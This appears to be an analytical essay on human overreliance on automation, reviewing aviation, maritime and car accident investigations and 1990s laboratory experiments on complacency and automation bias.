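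Heino and colleagues, though careful critics, describe the small favour as five pages "instead of ten", which repeats the common mistake about page counts and also gets the larger number wrong. *Psychology's own mindfulness* places Langer's early work in line with the theoretical priorities of the 1970s, which may help explain its early influence. Its later popularity probably owes more to how good a story it makes. The condition about big favours spoils that story, and retellings usually leave it out.

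A fair citation would include the counts and the size of the favour. In one New York library, people asked for a small favour agreed about as often after an empty reason as after a real one, and the two groups together agreed more often than people who heard no reason. With big favours, the empty reason made no difference. The samples were small, and later studies have given mixed results. A writer can cite the study as an early demonstration that the form of a request may matter apart from its content, and as the source of the idea for later experiments with computer explanations. It does not support a general claim that people ignore reasons, or any estimate of how often they do.

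## Accidents blamed on reliance on automation, in aircraft, ships and cars

Aviation researchers worried about crews who relied on automation to fly the plane. One of their examples was Eastern Air Lines Flight 401. As it prepared to land at Miami on the night of 29 December 1972, the green light that would have confirmed that the nose wheel had locked in place failed to come on.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot. The captain and first officer then struggled with the light's jammed cover, while the second officer went below the flight deck to check the wheel by eye. At 11:40:38 p.m. a half-second chord sounded, signalling that the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude, but nobody remarked on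 it. A minute later a controller asked how things were coming along, and the crew replied that they would like to turn back. Seven seconds before the aircraft flew into the Everglades, the first officer noticed that something had happened to the altitude. The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause said that the crew failed to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes because the landing gear problem had distracted them. It did not mention the autopilot. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary by the Federal Aviation Administration, gives the cause as an autopilot disconnection that the crew failed to notice. Both descriptions fit the events, but only the second makes this an accident about automation. The recorders would have captured much the same thing whether the crew trusted the autopilot to hold the altitude or stopped thinking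 about altitude because everyone in the cockpit was busy with a light bulb.

The controller made the opposite mistake and discounted a correct reading. His radar display showed the aircraft at 900 feet a few seconds before he called, but he testified that he called because it was nearing the edge of his airspace, and that he had no doubt about its safety. Discounting the reading was sensible, because brief errors in the displayed altitude were common and he would have needed more than one sweep of the radar to confirm a real deviation.

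### Wiener and Curry on the cockpit

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, cited the Miami crash as a failure to monitor. They thought engineers should ask whether a cockpit task ought to be automated, rather than whether it can be. They wrote that autopilots tend to fail so "gracefully" that the crew may not notice until the aircraft is far out of position. A Pan American 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic lost its autopilot this way and spiralled down 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

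Not all of their other cases show people trusting machines too much. In 1979 a twin-engine Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device meant to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. The device detects a loss of power and turns the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. A broken hose triggered it on a healthy engine, the crew shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

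At Denver in 1976, a false stall warning went off just as a DC-9 was about to leave the ground. The airspeed and nose angle were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, but they aborted and ran off the end of the runway. At Rochester in 1978, a crew ignored a valid ground proximity alarm that sounded three times, and the captain landed 61 knots too fast.

The Denver case also shows why obeying a false alarm can be reasonable. Wiener and Curry point out that the pilots had a split second to choose between stopping, which would probably cause a survivable accident on the runway, and taking off in an aircraft that might not fly. A pilot who thought the alarm was probably false could still have chosen to stop.

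Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Crews learn to handle equipment that fails often, and they seldom have to step in when equipment almost never fails. Moderately reliable equipment may seem dependable but still fail often enough to surprise them. Wiener and Curry offered this as a plausible guess, without data.

They also worried about lost skill. One training manager wrote that good first officers became complacent after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, and his airline doubled part of their training when they moved to an older aircraft. But Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying proficiency, and they noted that many pilots already switched off the autopilot to stay in practice.

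### Bainbridge's ironies

Three years later, in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why such failures should be expected even from competent, well-motivated people. She was mainly concerned with industrial plants but took some examples from aviation.

She begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to remove them. Designers make errors too, so some of the plant's problems will come from its design. The operator also keeps every task that the designer doesn't know how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about as a whole. In practice, they are usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

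Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

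Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system does not have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

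Bainbridge finally argues that a person who monitors a decision-making computer "has been given an impossible task". If a company installs the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the job, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it to the computer's when the two disagree.

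Bainbridge's argument applies even to operators who don't overestimate the machine. Someone who knows that a controller fails once in five years will still be out of practice, and probably looking elsewhere, when it does. If Bainbridge is right, many failures that look like overtrust would happen however well operators were taught the machine's limits. She wanted instead for automatic systems to fail obviously, and for operators to control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, to practise on a simulator. Where a failure would develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

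The paper is five pages long and reports no new experiment. Its claim that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible" is too strong taken literally, since people sometimes catch them, but it has been a good predictor of which people will struggle and when.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Soon after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without correcting for drift from wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. About 34 hours into the voyage, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt.

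The receiver had signalled the change with a brief chirp and the small letters "DR" on its display. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used the same GPS receiver that was guiding the autopilot, so their plots always matched the autopilot's position. An independent radio-navigation receiver on the bridge gave a much better position, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed.

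On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar echo roughly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but the echo came from a different buoy, miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy on the route but told the master that he had. Lookouts later reported lights that did not belong on the planned course, then blue and white water ahead.

In its 1997 report on the grounding, the safety board named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as a probable cause. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

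This accident is one of the better examples of overtrust, because contradictory evidence was available for more than a day and several officers had time to look at it. The chief officer did look for outside confirmation, though, and believed the false buoy provided it, so he was partly seeing what he expected to see.

### Asiana 214 and the return of manual flying

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach in clear weather.

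The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The aircraft was too high, so he selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Together, these actions switched the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, to a mode that did not control speed. He believed it would still control speed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target of 137 before the crew tried to climb away.

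The airspeed display was in front of the pilots, and so were the lights beside the runway, which showed that the aircraft was too low. In its 2014 report, the board gave the probable cause as the crew mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control, monitoring airspeed inadequately and deciding too late to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included fatigue and an automatic system so complicated that neither Boeing's documentation nor Asiana's training explained it adequately. Elsewhere in the report, the board attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

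The term "overtrust" doesn't fit the pilot's central mistake well. He wrongly believed the autothrottle was controlling speed, a mistake a person can make even when they judge the device's reliability correctly. If the mode he thought was active had been on, he would have been right to trust it. The failure to look at the airspeed is closer to complacency, but a tired pilot struggling with an unfamiliar approach may miss it for other reasons. Asiana also encouraged its crews to use as much automation as possible, which left them little practice at flying an approach by hand.

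In January 2013, shortly before the crash, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable, because it had found an increase in handling errors. Since March 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise specific manual tasks in a simulator, including slow flight, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and departures and arrivals by hand. The rules also require a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to monitor the flight according to the airline's procedures.

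The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management*, issued in November 2022, treats manual flying, managing the automation and monitoring as parts of one job. It recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in the simulator. This recommendation is close to what Bainbridge proposed for control rooms, and to what some of Wiener and Curry's pilots were already doing on their own. Advisory circulars are not binding, so what a pilot does in practice depends heavily on the airline.

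### Cars that still need a driver

Partial automation in cars handles steering and speed, so drivers, like pilots, must watch the system and be ready to take over. They do this without the advantages pilots have, which include years of training, usually a second pilot and often minutes to sort out a problem. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) notes that in all its earlier investigations of such systems, the board attributed the crash at least partly to inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance.

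In 2016, a driver died when his Tesla hit a truck near Williston, Florida. He had held the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes, and the truck should have been visible to him for about ten seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2017 report listed the truck driver's failure to yield first in its statement of probable cause, followed by the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. People who blame the crash on the car driver's overtrust usually leave out the truck driver. The report also faulted the design of Tesla's Autopilot, which had allowed the car driver to disengage for long periods and to use it in ways the manufacturer warned against.

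In March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla in Mountain View, California, out of its lane and into the triangular area between a highway and an exit ramp, where it hit a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. The NTSB calls this a clear example of intentional misuse, because he was playing a game on his phone. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before. If he was right, he knew about the failure that killed him, so ignorance of the system's limits can't explain why he looked away. Perhaps he believed the problem had gone away, or was too absorbed in the game to notice where he was.

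Five days earlier, a self-driving Uber test car had killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and each time discarded the record of her movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking for when Uber's own system was in control. The employee on board to step in was watching a television show on her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the collision.

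The safety board's 2019 report named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Her job was much like the one Bainbridge described. She had to watch for rare failures, at night, on a repetitive route, and Uber had recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She clearly neglected her duty, but nobody established how reliable she thought the car was.

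### The Ford crashes of 2024

The board's latest findings concern two Ford Mustang Mach-Es whose drivers were using BlueCruise, which lets them take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. A camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. It triggers an alert when the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer.

On the night of 24 February 2024, one of these cars, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph, hit a Honda standing in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, during which he received two alerts. In the last five seconds he looked at the centre screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the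 road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. The car covered about 175 feet during the longest look at the screen. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

The driver had a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, but he may not have known how little help to expect from the car. At speeds above 65 mph, Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles, because it was worried about false alarms and sudden braking for bridges and signs. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but Ford told investigators it would not expect the system to respond to a stopped car at that speed in the dark. The driver could easily have made the mistake about cruise control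 that Liu and Hiraoka describe.

The second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, killed two people who had stopped in the left lane. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. An image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the software counted looking at the phone as looking through the windshield.

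The NTSB included overreliance in the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio it inferred this from the driver's glances, the earlier alerts and signs that he understood the system, such as the 11,970 miles on a car he had bought new. The evidence for overreliance is weaker in Philadelphia, where investigators did not interview the driver and could not establish how familiar she was with BlueCruise. They relied partly on the way she seemed to be holding her phone to avoid alerts. She may well have been relying on the car, but she was also drunk, speeding and holding a phone, and could have crashed without any automation.

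At each crash site, another attentive driver avoided the stopped vehicles, which supports the finding that the Ford drivers could have reacted. In San Antonio, a woman driving manually reached the Honda seconds before the Ford did and narrowly changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, a driver swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. The difficulty both had suggests that the margin was smaller than "12 seconds of clear road" implies.

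### Who pays, and who has to keep records

Courts have also divided the blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had bent down to find a dropped phone and killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. The jury found him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The driver testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. This is more direct evidence of what a driver believed than investigators usually get, although he had an obvious reason to say it.

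The Philadelphia driver is charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date. According to KTVZ, Ford emphasised that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That can be true even if the design encouraged inattention, since the monitoring camera worked as Ford had intended.

In March 2026 the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to require carmakers to record what partial automation was doing before a crash and to install better driver monitoring. In 2025 the regulator had dropped a planned proposal on recording such data, and in June of that year it relaxed the deadline for reporting a fatal crash from one day to five. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their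 safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, and since July 2026 it has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles.

### What an investigation can establish

In these findings, "overreliance" describes behaviour. The NTSB defines it as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. Anyone who looks away from the road with BlueCruise engaged meets this definition, whatever they believe about the car. Using the finding as evidence that drivers trust their cars too much would be circular unless something else, such as an interview, shows what they believed.

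Hindsight makes the missed evidence look more obvious than it was. Investigators know which moment mattered and can work backwards from it to the chime, the buoy or the brake lights. The people involved did not know this at the time, and they had probably ignored similar signals many times without harm. The NTSB partly accounts for this by noting that a driver on a nearly empty highway does not expect a stopped car. It cites a 2022 laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time.

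Investigators also see only the cases that ended badly. Even if every driver who crashed had been looking away, investigators can learn little about the risk without knowing how often drivers look away and arrive safely. Likewise, there is no accident to investigate when a crew trusts a correct ground proximity warning and climbs away. Crashes into terrain fell dramatically after Congress required these warnings in 1974, but Wiener and Curry wrote that nobody could know how many lives the device had saved. *The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 paper that takes its title from Bainbridge, makes the related point that the human variability engineers treat as a liability is also what makes their procedures and automation work at all.

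Official crash counts do not allow a fair comparison between carmakers. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation to the US regulator, about 85 percent of the total from all carmakers, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars transmit automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The difference therefore partly reflects how each company finds out about crashes, and neither count comes with the number of miles driven.

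Accident reports are much better at showing how a failure can happen than how often it does. The Royal Majesty case shows that several trained officers can follow a wrong position for more than a day with a better one available on the same bridge. But no case in this section shows how the same people would have done without the machine. Some ships ran aground before GPS, and distracted drivers hit stopped cars long before BlueCruise. Measuring the effect of automation requires a controlled comparison with manual work, which experimenters began to make systematically in the 1990s.

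## Laboratory experiments on complacency and automation bias, 1993 to 2000

Experimenters can schedule a machine's failures, show the same failures to every participant and count how many people notice, which accident investigators can't do. Investigators also had only a loose definition of complacency. NASA's incident reporting system defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Someone coding a report can see that a pilot missed a warning, but has to guess whether the pilot was self-satisfied and assumed the system was working.

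Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quoted this definition but called the term poorly defined. They measured something simpler, the share of automation failures that people caught. Their short report gave the first results of a study that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published with a second experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which became the standard reference.

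### Automation that never changes

In the first experiment, 24 adults aged 19 to 43 did three tasks at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and watched four meters for faults. Automation did most of the fault monitoring.

When a meter's pointer drifted from its normal position, the automation usually turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. After that the fault corrected itself, so people who missed a fault might never have found out.

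Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. Some people had automation with constant reliability. For half of them it caught 14 faults in every block (87.5 percent), and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25 percent). For everyone else, the automation switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The constant and variable groups therefore had about the same number of failures to catch over the whole experiment, and differed only in whether the automation's reliability changed.

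The prediction came from Ellen Langer's 1989 book *Mindfulness*, which described "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that a person forms on first meeting something and strengthens each time it reappears in the same form. Parasuraman and colleagues reasoned that people would settle on a view of automation that performed consistently, even if badly, and would stay more open-minded about automation whose performance kept changing. This links Langer's work to machines much more directly than the photocopier study does, although it concerns how often people check the automation, not how they respond to empty reasons.

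As predicted, the variable-reliability group caught more failures than the constant-reliability group in every block except the first, where the two did not differ significantly. The variable-reliability group's detection rate rose above 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to catch all 16 faults per block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

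Both groups had detected faults equally well when they practised by hand, and they responded equally fast, so neither skill nor speed explains why the variable-reliability group detected more. That group also did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so it had not detected more faults by neglecting those tasks. The constant-reliability group apparently could have watched the meters more closely without doing much worse at the other tasks.

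In the second experiment, people had only the meters to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues report that these participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Since the automation was the same, trust in it can't be the whole explanation. This is consistent with Bainbridge's point that people are bad at monitoring for long periods when very little happens, because at the reliability levels in the first experiment a failure came every few minutes.

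The instructions in the first experiment may have lowered detection. The experimenters told people that the monitoring task would be automated and that they should focus on the other two tasks, then added that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. Such instructions are demand characteristics, cues from which participants infer what is expected of them. Someone who mostly watched the joystick task was partly doing as instructed. But both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions don't explain the difference between the groups.

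The level of constant reliability made no significant difference, which is more surprising. People whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes had a much better reason to watch the meters than people whose automation missed two. If people ignored the meters because it was efficient, the first group should have watched more. The experiment was too small to rule out such a difference, though. An even split would put only about six people at each constant level, and those with the better automation could score only 0, 50 or 100 percent in a block.

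The experiment also did not test Wiener and Curry's guess that moderately reliable equipment is the most dangerous, because even the better automation missed one fault in eight, which would be terrible for an aircraft system. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even with reliability between 99 and 100 percent, but they did not test automation that reliable.

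A separate experiment in the 1992 report tested how people perform when they resume manual control of an automated task. Eighteen people worked by hand for ten minutes, had one of their three tasks automated for ten minutes and then did it by hand again, repeating the cycle four times. A control group of six never had a task automated and spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated one. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, especially early on, and returning to manual control caused no lasting loss. The loss of skill that worried Bainbridge evidently takes longer than ten minutes to develop. People were less good at supervising, and afterwards reported between a quarter and a half of the small deviations the experimenters had introduced into the automated tasks.

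### The engine fire that was not there

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied whether professional pilots would act on a false warning when better evidence was on display. That error seems harder to excuse than missing a fault while busy with a joystick. The pilots flew modern "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show most information on screens, and the simulated flights gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors.

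Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known event. The pilots were flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the pilots' preparation, the experimenters reminded them that they could check for an engine fire with five other indicators. In flight, the alerting system displayed a false engine fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

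On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They thus rejected a possible defense of the shutdowns, that an unnecessary shutdown is less risky than a burning engine.

Many pilots also seem to have believed they had seen other signs of fire, though none had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that pilots remembered several indicators confirming the fire and gave them as their reason for shutting down the engine. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and reports it from both the 1998 study and one published in 2001.

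These memories are a clue to whether people had attended to the evidence, and the photocopier study had no such clue. A pilot who had looked at the indicators, seen no sign of fire and decided to believe the message anyway should remember a conflict. These pilots remembered the indicators agreeing with the message, which suggests that they either did not look or did not take in what they saw.

However, the pilots were questioned after they had made the decision. Pilots who have just shut down an engine may falsely remember evidence that would have justified it, whatever they noticed at the time. The experiment can't show whether the pilots misperceived the evidence or misremembered it later. Either is a problem for accident investigators, because a crew's honest account of what they checked may include things that never happened. The pilots' accounts could be checked against the simulator's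 records, but investigators often have no record of where a crew looked.

The fire event also lacks a comparison with pilots who had no automated warning. Aviation Today gives one from a study by other researchers, in which 25 percent of the pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of the crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically. The difference is large, but it combines the effect of automatic sensing with the effects of other differences between electronic and paper checklists.

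### The same gauges with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a cleaner comparison with 80 students. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Each student completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

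Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The other half had the same instruments but no aid. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty advice, but that the other instruments were always correct. At the end, all 40 of these students remembered that the instruments were accurate.

The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It gave no prompt for six, where participants could make omission errors, and a wrong instruction for another six, where they could make commission errors.

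| Aid's behaviour | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| No prompt | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Wrong prompt | 6 | 3.92 followed | No prompt to follow |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Both groups had the same events, gauges and joystick task, and only the aid differed, so the experiment provided controlled evidence that accident reports could not. Students also followed the aid's wrong instructions 65 percent of the time. Only one student never followed them, and 23 percent followed all six.

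The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided students 65 percent accuracy on the unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which is 59 percent accuracy. The 65 percent is probably the commission error rate, put there by mistake.

The 3 percent miss rate covers only the six critical events, where any response counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. Students without the aid failed to respond correctly to about 18 percent of the 88 other events, so the 3 percent figure doesn't show that people working by hand catch 97 percent of everything. The large difference between the groups on the six critical events is still convincing, because the same standard applied to both.

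Students with the aid got about five more of the 100 events right than students without it, a significant difference. The published abstract states that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not overall. The five-event difference understates the aid's benefit, because the totals add up only if the unaided students received credit for all six events on which the aid gave wrong instructions, although they received no such instructions. On the other 94 events, the aided students got about 87 right and the unaided students about 78.

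By a rough calculation, students would have done better without the aid if it had failed on more than about 20 percent of events. In the experiment it failed on 12 percent. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and reduced them by about 0.52 for each one it got wrong, averaging the two kinds of failure. The calculation assumes that students would not have become more careful with a worse aid. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although an airline would not.

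The aided students did not always follow the aid, although their overall score of 88.67 percent almost exactly matched its own 88 percent. They failed on about five of the events it handled correctly but caught or resisted between five and six of its 12 failures, so their losses and gains roughly cancelled out.

### Relying on an aid without believing in it

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that it announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when both true figures were 94 percent. By Lee and See's standard of calibration, the average student trusted the aid too little. Yet the students missed two in five of the events it left out and followed most of its wrong instructions.

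This is a serious problem for anyone who uses commission errors to measure misplaced belief. The students gave their estimates at the end, after catching some of the failures, and may have had a higher opinion of the aid earlier. But they knew from the start that the gauges were right and the aid might be wrong, so the errors look more like a failure to check than a mistaken judgement about which source to believe.

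Students who thought the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds, and so did those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges. Agreement about off-loading correlated strongly with commission errors, at 0.66. Skitka's report contradicts itself on perceived reliability. In its table, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but the text reports the opposite. The table makes more sense, but the cause could run either way, since a student who catches more of the aid's mistakes will both avoid errors and think it less reliable.

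Failing to check was not clearly unreasonable. The joystick task demanded constant attention and the aid's instructions were usually right, so a student who verified every instruction would have diverted a lot of attention to avoid a few errors. The experiment did not establish how much tracking accuracy a correct button press was worth. However, the aided students tracked the target no better than the unaided ones and reported just as much effort, so any attention they saved on the gauges had no apparent benefit.

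A second experiment in the same report found similar errors among 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, all with an aid. They made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each. Both rates were lower than in the first experiment, especially for omissions, but students still followed wrong instructions more often than they resisted them.

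### Students and professionals

The students' 65 percent and the pilots' "virtually all" are not directly comparable because the two groups faced different failures. The students faced six minor errors about gauges and map points in a task they had just learned, whereas the pilots faced an engine fire, which they had learned to treat as an emergency. The two experiments therefore can't show whether expertise raises or lowers the error rate.

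They do show that expertise is not enough to prevent the errors. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which covered the wider literature, also found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

Mosier argues that experience can even work against a pilot, who may see what usually goes with a fire warning instead of what is there. The phantom memories fit this idea well, because a pilot knows what an engine fire should look like and can fill in a missing indicator, while a student who learned about the gauges 20 minutes earlier has few expectations to draw on. But the idea remains untested without students' memories of the same event for comparison.

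Pilots also behave more sensibly in some experiments than their responses to the fire warning suggest. In a study that Mosier and others published in 2007, pilots who met conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis, checked more sources and double-checked more often. When they had to decide quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Since these pilots could notice contradictions, an engine fire message may produce so many errors partly because it makes pilots feel they have no time to check it.

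The students are better subjects for isolating the effect of automation because they had no prior experience with the aid and the experimenters could tell them exactly which instruments to trust. Pilots bring years of experience with real warnings into the simulator, which makes their errors harder to interpret but more relevant to flying.

### Experiments without danger

Nobody in these experiments could get hurt, and in the 1993 study a missed fault disappeared after ten seconds without consequences. People would probably watch the meters more closely if a miss could kill them, so the low detection rates may not carry over to a cockpit. The difference between steady and changing automation is more likely to carry over because both groups had equally little to lose, but it might shrink if danger made everybody watch closely, much as it disappeared when people had nothing else to do.

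The lack of danger could have made the pilots either quicker or slower to shut down the engine. Shutting down a simulated engine is harmless, so they may have done it more readily than they would in the air, but a real fire would give them a stronger reason to act at once. The phantom memories seem less likely to depend on the setting. If anything, a pilot who has to explain a real shutdown to an employer has more reason to remember it as justified.

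The students' commission errors are the hardest to apply outside the laboratory. They were earning course credit, an event came up about every 40 seconds, and it cost them nothing to press the button that the aid recommended. I would not expect 65 percent to hold for

 operators whose mistakes have consequences. The experiment was also unrealistic in the opposite direction. The aid failed 12 times in just over an hour, which gave students far more reason to be suspicious than an operator gets from equipment that fails once a year.

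Some researchers have tried to raise the stakes in the simulator. Cafarelli and Hansman (2010), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, had military pilots fly combat and non-combat missions under simulated high risk. Simulated risk can make a mistake feel more serious, but the pilots still know it won't injure them.

Observations of real flights provide a partial check on the laboratory results. In a study published by the Flight Safety Foundation, observers recorded 899 deviations from procedure on 60 flights. Of these, 391 were in monitoring, or between six and seven per flight. On one flight, a first officer left the pressurisation system in the wrong mode, and the pilots missed it on two checklists that both covered that panel. Evidently, crews can monitor poorly even when the danger is real. But not every deviation was an error, and without a comparison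 to less automated aircraft, it is unclear how much of the poor monitoring comes from automation.

### Aviators and air traffic control since 2025

The US Army recently tested experienced aviators on a task battery derived from the one in the 1993 study. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours managed four tasks at once. They could turn on automation for any task or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two of the four trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

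The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels, and their answers to two trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. The type of task mattered more. They turned the automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for managing fuel and other resources, but in only 24 of 68 for monitoring the system. They also accepted prompts more often when they felt busier.

This seems to repeat, with professionals, the 1992 finding that the level of constant reliability made no difference. The support is weak, because 17 people may be too few to reveal a modest effect, and five-minute trials gave them little chance to tell 70 percent reliability from 90 percent. The trials were also shorter than the 10 to 20 minutes it took for the difference in detection to appear in the earlier study. Each 10 percent increase in use of the automation went with a gain of about one point in the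 task score, so using it wasn't a mistake. As with Skitka's students, it did not make the work feel easier, which Ranes and colleagues take as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring it.

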